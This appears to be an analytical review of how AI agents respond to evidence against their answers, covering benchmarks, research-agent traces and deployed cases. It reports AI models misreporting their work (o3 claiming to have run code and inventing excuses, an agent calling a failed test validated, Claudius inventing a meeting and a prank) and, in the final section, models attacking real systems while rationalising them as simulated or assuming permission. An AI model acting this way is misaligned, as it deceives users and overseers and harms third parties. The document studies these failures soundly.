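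Four synthetic genetics problems from a second benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, support the same conclusion, since they gave the agents little to remember. The Claude agents' answers changed in step with the edited data in 53% of comparisons, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). The answers were still often inaccurate. In one problem, Opus 5.5 estimated the difference between two groups as 1.87. After Zhang and Li swapped the groups, it answered −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so the benchmark gave it no credit either time, although its answer had followed the change in the data exactly.

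### Why grading one run is not enough

Zhang and Li prove that no grader can establish from a single run whether an answer depends on the evidence. Any run on the original data could have come from an agent that would change its answer if the data were different, or from one that would keep its answer even if the data were reversed. The steps and the answer would be identical, so a grader given only that run has to score both agents the same.

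The proof rules out certainty, but a single run can still be informative. An agent that calculates and cites the deciding statistic is more likely to have relied on the data than one that never opens the file. Laudan similarly argued that what logic permits does not settle what is reasonable. The proof also applies to Zhang and Li's test, since two agents could respond identically to all three edits and differently to a fourth.

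They then calculated the probability that a grader scores a run on reversed data higher if it follows the reversal than if it does not, counting ties as half. A grader that always prefers the run that follows the evidence gets 1, and one with no preference gets 0.5. The benchmark's own score got 0.11. This is mostly a consequence of the design, because the benchmark still marked answers against the original key.

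Language model judges had a better chance of noticing the problem, since they read a condensed record of each run, including any statement that evidence was missing. But they were also given the original answer key and weren't told that the data might have been edited. Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.10. When the instructions added that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer, the scores rose to 0.83 and 0.73. So the judges could see the problem, but their original instructions led them to grade agreement with the key.

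A model's memory can also distort its grading when it acts as a judge. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) had GPT-4o mark answers against a key on 50 examples. Its agreement with human graders was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 among the humans. In one disagreement, an answer about treating toothache was correct according to the key, but GPT-4o rejected it because it also repeated dangerous advice from the passage it was based on.

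### Can a scientist distrust the data?

An agent might be right to keep its answer after a reversal. The hamstring question is about which marker the researchers used, and editing a file doesn't change that. Data that make PAX7 look like an endothelial marker are also more likely to contain an error than to overturn what biologists know about PECAM1.

Sonnet 5 made this argument openly on another question. RHO is the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the rod cells of the retina, and Zhang and Li had moved its activity in the data from rods to cones. Sonnet found RHO highest in cones, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology. If Sonnet was 99.9% sure beforehand that RHO is most active in rods and 99% sure that the column was right, then by Strevens's formula it should still be 91% sure about rods after seeing the data. Its excuse was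 also essentially true, since Zhang and Li had altered the column.

Sonnet's reply is a fairly good rescue because it names a specific fault, has support from outside the file, and is easy to test. If only the RHO column is wrong, other genes typical of rods should still be most active in the cells labelled as rods. Zhang and Li object that the agent doubted only the evidence that contradicted the expected answer, but looking harder at a surprising measurement is reasonable if one is willing to accept it when the check finds nothing wrong. Evidence-grounded accuracy gives no credit for such a reply, so it measures whether answers depend on the supplied data, not whether the agent reasoned well.

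Zhang and Li's main reply to this defence is that in most runs where the agent kept its old answer, it never mentioned a conflict. A scientist who distrusts a dataset would be expected to say so. They add that agents followed only 67% of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in how common a cell type is, even though these give less reason to suspect an error.

The second argument is weaker than it looks. The 67% comes from only seven questions. The Claude agents followed every reversal on four of them, none on two, and two thirds on the seventh. Zhang and Li acknowledge that two of the three exceptions allow another defensible analysis. Without those two, the figure rises to 80%, compared with 58% on the eleven questions about genes. With so few questions this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that agents resist data more when it is implausible. But when Zhang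 and Li sorted the questions into five types, the agents followed the smallest share of reversals (17%) on questions about which gene becomes more active in a disease or mutation. There were only two of these, one of them about deep tooth decay. General knowledge of biology gives a much less certain answer to such questions than to the question of where RHO is active, so a strong prior is harder to justify.

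Hiding the gene names shows that prior knowledge competes with the data, but not whether the agents gave that knowledge too much weight. A scientist with good reasons to trust textbook biology would also follow the data once the names were gone, because they could no longer apply what the textbook says.

The missing explanations are therefore the strongest evidence against the agents. Most of these runs offer no auxiliary hypothesis, so in the classification above they are closer to silent retention than to ad hoc rescue. Readers have no explanation to check, unlike with the RHO column, and may not learn that any evidence needed explaining.

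Agents did give some warning, however, when they were required to rate how well the data supported their answer. They claimed full support in only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversal. A reader who sees "partially supports" can tell that something is wrong, but not what. In some runs, the agent admitted the problem without explaining it away. After one swap, Opus 5.5 wrote that it had chosen the gene HES1 by ruling out the others, "not because the data show it".

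All the main results come from 18 questions in one field, each with a fixed set of options. This format makes it easier to reach an answer by elimination and gives the agent little reason to explain itself. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test in the same field by swapping two labels for groups of cells and leaving the measurements unchanged. Many models changed the result back to fit the expected biology, or followed the data only partly. Changing the labels back could be the right response if the agent had first used the measurements to confirm the swap.

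### A rabbit with four ears

The defence fails when a question is explicitly about the evidence. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, one normal and one with an unusual number of some feature, such as a rabbit with four ears. They asked how many of that feature the subject had. Knowing that rabbits normally have two ears is no reason to doubt that a clear picture shows one with four.

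Sixteen models that take images as input averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. Telling them that some pictures had been altered and that they should count only what they saw raised their accuracy to just 53.8%. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) had already found that models fail to count altered features, and that accuracy almost doubles when the background is hidden. These results suggest that recognizing a familiar subject prompts models to recall a number instead of counting.

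### Believing documents and tools too readily

A high rate of following reversals does not prove good judgement, because an agent that treated every file as true would follow every reversal. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent in Zhang and Li's experiment, followed the most reversals. Many models rely too readily on written evidence. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that models often reverse their verdict on a claim when a document reverses its position, and that documents strongly influence their answers to health questions whether or not the documents are reliable.

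Earlier studies disagreed about whether models rely on remembered facts or defer to documents. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that these studies tested different situations. When a false statement preceded a factual question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When the models had first given their own answer, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Part of the drop may come from the wording, since the second prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed. Models also resisted false statements more often on well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick adopted them on 84.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 53.8% of those about famous ones.

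Instructing a model to rely on its memory helps, but a contradictory passage still lowers its accuracy. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge, and it was right 89.2% of the time when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge. Accuracy fell to 71.8% when the passage contradicted it with an implausible claim, and to 33.7% when the claim was plausible.

Agents can also abandon correct answers when their tools return false results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into the results of web searches, code and summaries by other models. The 14 models tested adopted the false result 56.4% of the time for searches and 33.5% for code, on questions they could answer correctly without tools. For example, all 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to the monkey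 Albert II after receiving altered search results. In a smaller search test, four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, abandoned 33 to 40% of their correct answers.

On calculations, six models gave up a correct answer 39.4% of the time when a code tool supplied a false number, but only 0.2% of the time when the user did. The conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the models could use tools. Still, a model that depends this heavily on where a number comes from is not evaluating the number on its merits. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) found that agents sometimes adopted a false result even after checking it.

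A test can separate good deference from bad only if it establishes whether the model or the tool is right. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether a model's own answer was correct before showing it a correct or incorrect tool result. Four small models followed the tool in 86 to 93% of cases where it was correct and they were wrong, but kept their own answer in only 6.5 to 17.1% of cases where they were correct and the tool was wrong. A preference for the tool's result, whether or not it was correct, accounts for most of both findings, including the apparently sensible updating in the first.

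Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five frontier models documents that contradicted facts the models had learned. The most common failure was *silent adoption*, in which the model follows the document without mentioning the conflict. About a third of the multiple-choice responses mentioned the conflict, and those were much more likely to keep the learned answer. In a separate set of realistic writing tasks, models flagged almost all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to question.

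A model that adopts a false result may still have noticed the conflict and mentioned it in its full reasoning, even if its final answer doesn't. In Yang and colleagues' search and code experiments, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false result warned the user. Yet when two Qwen models adopted a false result from code, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96% of the time and usually included the correct value. For two GPT models, the reasoning mentioned a conflict only 4 to 14% of the time, but Yang and colleagues had only summaries of that reasoning, which may omit such remarks.

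## Records of research agents at work

Traces also show what agents do with the results of tests they choose themselves. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly required following a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required working out something hidden, such as the structure of an unknown molecule or the metal ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

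### From a trace to a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues analysed the reasoning in 626 of these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in short overlapping stretches and labelled its steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments to an answer. It then drew arrows between related steps to show, for example, that a test produced evidence, that the evidence contradicted a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis revised another. Every label and arrow needed a supporting quotation from the trace.

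They then searched the graphs for fixed patterns. An untested claim is a hypothesis with no arrow to a test. Evidence counts as not taken up if no arrow leads from it to a later step. The table shows the percentage of traces that contain each pattern. The figures for single models are averages across tasks, so their average does not exactly match the first column.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
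|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Untested claim | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Beliefs never updated | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Revision after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

As Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains, the 68% is the share of traces in which agents ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence they ignored. An agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave some of it unused. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the most tool calls, has the highest rate of unused evidence even though it revised its hypotheses most often.

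An agent can also ignore evidence that doesn't contradict its claims. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 molecules that included the right answer. It wrote that it was looking back at the list, but then tested a molecule with 16 carbon atoms, which could not have been on the list because the molecules there had 18. The agent overlooked useful information, but nothing on the list contradicted what it had claimed. Similarly, an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no need to change it, so the 71% is not a failure rate.

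A more relevant pattern is "contradiction without repair", in which something contradicts a hypothesis and the agent neither revises the hypothesis nor proposes an alternative. This occurred in 23% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS-120B's. But the pattern covers both agents that explained the contradiction away and agents that ignored it.

Ríos-García and colleagues describe another pattern, in which the agent keeps its hypothesis and adjusts its tests, as "ad-hoc rescue in the Popperian sense". It appeared in 4 to 17% of traces, depending on the model. Yet their table of patterns lists it among the productive habits. Changing the test can shield a hypothesis from evidence against it, but it can also be sensible, as when a cook replaces a broken thermometer. The graph records that the agent changed its test, but not whether it had a good reason.

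### Lost atoms and missing hydrogens

In one trace, a GPT-4o agent was simulating silicon with LAMMPS, a program that needs a file describing the forces between atoms. The agent mistook a folder for that file. After several errors, LAMMPS reported that it had lost all eight atoms in the simulation. The agent suggested that it had heated the silicon too quickly or had not let the silicon settle first, and said it would adjust both.

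Ríos-García and colleagues count six hypotheses and no revisions in this trace, and say that the mistaken belief about the folder persisted. But by the time the atoms disappeared, the agent's script named a file inside the folder, so the agent had corrected the path without saying so. Blaming the heating rate is a rescue if the core claim is that the rest of the script was right. The agent could test this explanation by rerunning the simulation with slower heating, though changing anything else at the same time would make the result harder to interpret. If the heating rate was not at fault, this was an ordinary wrong diagnosis. Ríos-García and colleagues do not establish what made the atoms disappear.

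The other case is a clear ad hoc rescue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule, partly from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, in which the size of a signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produced it. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, arguing that simulations are approximations and can have errors.

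The conflict can't be explained by a simulation putting a signal in slightly the wrong place, because the two CH₃ groups in an isopropyl group have six hydrogens however good the simulation is. The agent also cited a signal split into four lines as key evidence for its answer, but this signal counted against it too. Four lines normally indicate a hydrogen with three hydrogens on neighbouring carbon atoms. The corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six and should give seven lines.

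### How far to trust the labels

The silicon trace shows that the graphs can miss a correction. The labelling instructions made this more likely because they required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. Several of the patterns consist of a missing arrow, so leaving out uncertain arrows makes the agents look worse. Reading the traces in short stretches could also hide a link between evidence and a decision many steps later.

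Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels. This supports the labels and arrows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied, but is weaker evidence that it didn't leave any out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three models under study, so it was partly labelling its own work. Without similar graphs of chemists at work, we can't tell how unusual these rates are.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after refutation in 41% of its traces, so one of the researchers, N. M. Anoop Krishnan, put it too strongly when he told Science News that the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence against a line of investigation is clear. Newer models have since replaced all three of those tested. One of the three, GPT-OSS-120B, already writes out reasoning before it answers, although Science News says it remains to be seen how reasoning models would do. GPT-OSS-120B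 left evidence unused least often but also revised its hypotheses least often, so reasoning did not bring a general improvement.

### Telling muons from electrons

A graph shows whether an agent connected its evidence to its conclusion, but not whether the connection makes sense. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) compared agents' explanations with the agents' own numbers in a particle physics task. A charged particle flies past a light detector in ice, 10 to 25 metres away. The particle gives off light, and the detector records when each photon arrives. The agent can simulate 50 events at a time, and has to find out whether the arrival times can be used to tell muons from electrons.

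A muon flies straight and emits light at a fixed angle, so a short stretch of its path lights up the detector directly. Many photons arrive almost together, followed by a few stragglers. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, and their light arrives spread over about 10 nanoseconds (ns). One good measure is therefore the share of an event's photons that arrive within 1 ns of the first:

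early share = (photons arriving within 1 ns of the first) / (all photons in the event)

At 10 metres, this averages about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. An alternative measure, the standard deviation of the arrival times (σ), is on average about the same for both particles at 10 metres, and larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres because of the stragglers.

Eulig ran 28 episodes, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models, using four prompts. An episode counted as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's method reproduced the result it claimed, but the agent's explanation contradicted its own data or was more general than the data supported. This happened in 4 of the 20 Claude episodes and 3 of the 8 Gemini episodes.

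| What the prompt supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| A five-step procedure, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The formula for the early share and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two background claims, one false and one partly true | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The five-step procedure seems to have helped Claude. But four of those five agents used the number of photons or a statistical classifier and offered no physical explanation for it, so they could not have a wrong explanation under Eulig's rule.

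The three Claude cases with the open question are plain errors, not examples of explaining away, because the agents never extracted the counterevidence from their data. Each agent measured the share of photons in the first fifth or quarter of an event's own time range. At 10 metres this was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electron light arrives in a sharper initial burst. The electron share is higher because electron events there contain about eight times as many photons, so they are more likely to include a very late one. That photon stretches the time range, which puts most of the others in its first part. Calculating the share within 1 ns would have shown that muons have the sharper burst, but none of the three agents did this.

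### A planted falsehood and a false defence

The fourth prompt contained a false claim, that electrons should have the larger early share, and a partly true one, that σ should be larger for muons. All five Claude agents rejected the false claim after checking it against their data. The agent in episode 19 then chose σ as its main measure. It wrote that the geometry of a muon's path spreads the arrival times by 10 to 15 ns, and it dismissed the early share, claiming that the direction of the difference between electrons and muons was unreliable.

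Both statements conflict with the agent's own tables. At 10 metres, the spread σ was 6.73 ns for muons and 6.52 ns for electrons, well below 10 ns and nearly the same for both. The early share was higher for muons at all three distances (0.365 against 0.170, 0.365 against 0.200, and 0.363 against 0.338).

In Episode 19, the prompt asked the agent to calculate both σ and the early share and decide which was better, so its tables already held the numbers it needed to check its claims. The agent explained a lot but attempted no rescue, because it added no assumption to reconcile its claims with its tables and wrote as if they agreed. In the classification of responses, this is closest to silent retention, combined with error about what the tables contained. Eulig concludes that an agent can be honest about one claim and still fail to check the next.

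Under the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did explain away evidence against its claim. It claimed that a muon's long path makes σ larger for muons than for electrons, but in its own run at 25 metres σ was 8.04 ns for muons and 8.89 ns for electrons. It reported the reversal, attributed it to "increased photon scattering", and still called σ a robust indicator. It did not explain why scattering would affect electron events more.

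Chance is a better explanation for the contrary result. Only about four photons per event reach the detector at 25 metres, so the direction can easily reverse in a single run. It did so in 5 of the 26 runs that Eulig collected at that distance, but σ is again larger for muons when all the runs are combined. Gemini was therefore right about the direction at 25 metres but gave a poor reason for disregarding the contrary result. Simulating more events would have tested whether the reversal was due to chance.

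### Moving the claim to new conditions

Eulig proposes testing an agent's explanation under conditions that the agent did not use to justify it. Someone identifies the explanation, works out what it predicts under those conditions, for instance that σ will be larger for muons at 10 metres, and checks the prediction against existing data or one more simulation. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the claim before anyone relies on it. Unlike the edited-data experiments, this test leaves the data intact.

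The check caught four of the seven cases. Eulig caught the other three, which were plain errors with the open question, by recalculating the early share using the 1 ns window, but this requires already knowing a good measure. Eulig ran both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven does not show how well the checks would work on new ones. A wrong explanation can also predict the right direction.

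The check can also produce the opposite error. It assumes that the new data are good enough, so the Duhem-Quine problem applies to it as well. At 25 metres, even the early share was unreliable in 11 of 26 single runs, and one extra run there could easily count against a correct explanation.

The seven cases show that agents sometimes defend good results with bad explanations, but not how often they do so. Eulig was the only person to classify the episodes, and each Gemini model had one attempt per prompt.

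### Fifteen open problems

Newer agents have also attempted research that nobody had done before. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers and specified what each had to achieve to succeed. Nine agents each tried all 15. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and in 85 of them the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence.

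Such contradictions appeared in 14 of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers, but in only 5 of Claude Opus 5.5's, 3 of GPT-5.6-Sol's and none of GPT-6-Astra's. This suggests rapid improvement, but GPT-6-Astra's result needs an independent check because GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, and Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts only on papers by other models.

Lee and colleagues also read 64 of the traces and found "lenient self-verification" in 58. This category includes accepting a result despite contrary evidence, but also treating a narrow check as proof that the whole task is complete, and mistakes that the agent later repaired. In a project on colour perception, for example, an agent accepted an explanation, then rewrote the claim after finding that its own analysis contradicted it. The 58 traces therefore show that poor checking is common, but not how often agents explain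 away evidence against a wrong answer.

One trace does show an agent explaining away a failed test. Claude Opus 4.8 had written the same formula in two programs and tested whether their results agreed to within 0.0001. The largest difference was 0.0001185, so the test printed "FAIL". The agent attributed the difference entirely to the limited precision of the output file and declared the formula validated.

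This excuse is more specific than "simulations can have errors", and the agent could have tested it by printing more digits. But rounding in the file seems too small to explain the failure. LAMMPS, which produced the file, normally prints six significant digits, and rounding at that level would change these results by only about a millionth. Rounding in the test's settings is a likelier cause. The agent had typed in an exponent of 1.931, and an error in the next decimal place could change the result by nearly 0.0001. That would also be harmless, so the formula may have been right, but the agent had no basis for calling it validated after a failed test.

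Other failures did not involve explaining away evidence. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four versions of a method in two settings, but mistakenly left all four out of the schedule for one setting. It then wrote a program to check the completed work against that same schedule, so the program could not detect the omission and reported that all 41 runs had finished.

GPT-5.6-Sol found that its method did worse than the existing one when fitted to the full dataset and on three other materials. It tried many times to improve the method, then described these shortcomings in its paper. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped before reaching the goal, but it treated the evidence soundly, accepting the unfavourable results rather than rationalizing them.

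### Making an agent record its beliefs

In most of these traces, a reader has to infer what the agent believed and why it changed its mind. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a system that requires agents to record both. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and a reason for it, and can change the probability only by attaching evidence. It can call a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. If it cannot test a hypothesis further, it can shelve it by giving a reason. Nobody can delete earlier entries, so an agent cannot quietly lower a prior after seeing the result.

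The tasks concerned which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favors, and why. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 proposed that a particular electronic effect explained the pattern, with a probability of 0.50. It lowered this to 0.14 after seeing the evidence. The agent then proposed a modified version at 0.58, tested it, and lowered that to 0.18. This resembles someone trying to rescue a hypothesis by modifying it, then giving up when the modified version fails its own test.

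Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the system with an ordinary planning agent that used the same model, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, a belief update followed evidence 78% of the time. Part of this difference comes from the counting method, because the protocol has a tool for recording belief updates and the planning agent had no equivalent. The comparison did not measure which system's conclusions were more accurate.

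The protocol still relies on the agent's judgement. The agent chooses the new probability itself instead of calculating it by Bayes' rule, and it decides whether a computed result is trustworthy enough to count as evidence. An agent could therefore protect a favourite hypothesis by rejecting unwelcome results as unreliable, although those results would stay in the record for others to examine. Weaker models did not always use the system properly. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and carried out calculations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

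Across the three tasks, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same agent chose the starting probabilities, designed the tests and approved the evidence.

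## Cases from deployed systems

Users of ordinary chatbots have no protocol for recording what a model believed earlier. They read an answer, object to it and read the reply. Researchers, journalists and AI companies have described several such exchanges in enough detail to show what the model claimed, what contradicted it and how it explained the conflict. Some come from tests around a model's release rather than everyday use.

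### A prime number divisible by three

In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In one conversation o3 gave a number that it said was prime and that it claimed to have found by running a program. The number was divisible by 3. o3 blamed a copying error, and then said that the original number was lost because it had closed the session. o3 had no tool for running code in these tests, so no program had run.

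Arithmetic alone could not have tested o3's explanation that it had found a prime but copied it incorrectly. The explanation seems plausible at first, since it is specific and people do miscopy long numbers. For any n-digit number, 9n numbers differ from it in exactly one digit. Among long numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, about one in 0.92n is prime, so such a number has on average about ten primes that differ from it in one digit. Finding one of them would not show that o3 had started from it. The user needed either the original number or a record of the program. o3's second excuse made the original number unavailable, but a record of tool calls would have settled the matter immediately.

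Transluce reported that o3 repeatedly claimed to have run code and then invented justifications when questioned. Transluce was looking for this behaviour, so its findings do not show how often ordinary users would have encountered it.

It is less clear that o3 was trying to deceive anyone. It may instead have been improvising a role. A programmer asked how they found a prime would normally mention a program, and if the number turned out to be wrong, they might blame a copying error. A model playing that role would say the same things without intending to mislead. Transluce itself pointed out that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it had to reconstruct how it had arrived at its answer. The transcripts are consistent with both deception and improvisation. Either way, the rescue is ad hoc because o3 had nothing to support it.

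### Still 2024

In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model kept answering that the year was 2024, the last year in its training data. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, Gemini responded that he had uploaded AI-generated fakes and listed the "dead giveaways" in the images. He then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. After he turned it on, Gemini checked the headlines, found that they were true and responded with an apology.

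Gemini had some reason to distrust the evidence, which all came from one person. Anyone can type a false headline, image generators can produce a convincing photograph, and people regularly try to trick chatbots. But doubting the evidence that it was 2025 gave Gemini no reason to think that it was 2024. Developers finish collecting training data months before they release a model, so a model in use should expect the last year in its data to be over. Gemini could reasonably have said that it did not know the date.

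Gemini's "dead giveaways" are a worse error than its distrust. It looked for signs of forgery in the images because it had already decided that they were forged, so the signs it found were not an independent test. The search tool did provide one, because Karpathy could not have written what it returned. If he had been lying, the headlines should not have appeared there. When they did, Gemini dropped the hypothesis that he was lying, which meets the standard in the last of the four questions about rescues.

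Microsoft's Bing chatbot had made a similar mistake in February 2023, when it insisted to a user that it was still 2022.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes how the problem recurred in Gemini 3 Pro's visible thinking in February 2026, even with search available. When asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini wrote that the news reports it found suggested "alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were at the frontier, it treated names such as GPT-5.2 as fictional. In another case, it wrote that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and Gemini cited this as further support for that theory.

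In Karpathy's conversation, the suspicion concerned one user, so a source outside that user's control could refute it. If the suspicion covers the search engine and the clock, no such source is left. A suspicion this broad can also turn counterevidence into support, as it did with the date. Some of the news was surprising, but a model whose data end in 2024 should expect surprises in 2026, just as a person would after more than a year without news. A reader of the post proposed telling the model this.

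The suspicion mostly wasted time and had little effect on Gemini's answers, which were nearly always reasonable. On one question, Gemini planned to treat the search results as "current reality", with a disclaimer only if necessary. It did not hold the claim that it was 2024 by the behavioural definition used here, since it answered as if it were 2026. Another reader wondered whether the suspicion was a side effect of training models to resist instructions hidden in web pages, but nobody in the discussion had evidence for this.

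### An April Fool's explanation

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran for about a month. Anthropic's partner in the project was Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius reported discussing restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. During the night, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional home of the Simpsons.

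The next morning, Claudius promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes describe a meeting, which never took place, at which security told it that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe that it was a person. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

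Claudius gave up its claim to be human, so the story about the joke could support at most a different claim, that nothing was wrong with Claudius until somebody interfered with it. In the classification of responses, this is a revision with an invented reason for the earlier mistake. Anyone could have tested that reason by asking the security team. The timing also counts against it, because the trouble began on the afternoon before April Fool's Day.

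Claudius was partly right to suspect that people had misled it. It had been told that it was using email when it was using the messaging service Slack, and Andon Labs was playing the part of the wholesaler without saying so. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. Claudius stopped making the false claim, so an observer who looked only at the outcome would have concluded that it had corrected itself. But its explanation for the claim was also false, and anyone who believed that explanation would have looked for a prankster.

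### A simulation big enough for everything

The best-documented case of 2026 comes from security exercises rather than a product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines exercises in which models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they attacked real systems.

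Claude Mythos 5 kept describing what it found as part of a simulation. It interpreted real web addresses as signs of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed a harmful package that it had published, it treated them as scripted actors. It wrote that a website's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it again expressed fair confidence that the site was simulated.

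The model's initial assumption was reasonable, because it had been told that the exercise was a simulation and the first machines it encountered were simulated. But evidence that those machines were simulated gives little support to the much stronger claim that the whole internet was. One sweeping assumption can be more probable than many separate excuses, as in the earlier calculation about a broken test environment, but only if its prior is not too low. The prior is low here because a working copy of the internet, including payment companies and security scanners, would be expensive to build for one exercise.

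To test whether the model could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to other instances of Mythos 5. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its steps. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72% and did not raise the question in 27%.

Some of that gap is legitimate, because the other instances had not seen the instructions that gave Mythos 5 a good reason to expect a simulation. A strong prior should outweigh one ambiguous result but not hundreds, unless the simulation would have produced exactly the same results. Suppose the odds on a simulation start at 1,000 to 1 and each result is 1.5 times as probable on the real internet. Twenty independent results would multiply the odds on the real internet by about 3,300, enough to make it the more likely explanation.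 Mythos 5 could avoid that conclusion only by assuming that the simulation copied the internet perfectly, and it never systematically tested that assumption.

Changes in the model's own answers are harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By step 250, about 15% did, although nothing had happened that should have made a simulation more likely. When the model conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and said that everything was certainly simulated. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the risk from 5% to "1 to 2%" after a question that gave it no new information.

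Anthropic also edited the record and let models continue from there, much as Zhang and Li edited datasets. The table includes a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

| Model | Edit | Continued towards the real target |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | About 45% |
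| | Added signs that the system is real | About 45% |
| | Explicit statement that the system is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | About 69% |
| | Record showing that the company has existed for years | About 67% |
| | Notice on the site that access is not permitted | About 23% |
| | Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The added signs of reality raised the share of Mythos 5's continuations that said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet the model acted against the target just as often. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not explain why it persisted, and looks like a rationalization. The case does not fit the definition perfectly, because an explicit statement did stop the model, although in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan. Opus 4.7's assumption that it had permission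 did affect its behavior, since evidence against that assumption sharply reduced the attacks. Evidence that the company was real hardly affected them. Opus 4.7 was still careless, because it almost never questioned its permission until someone asked. When Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

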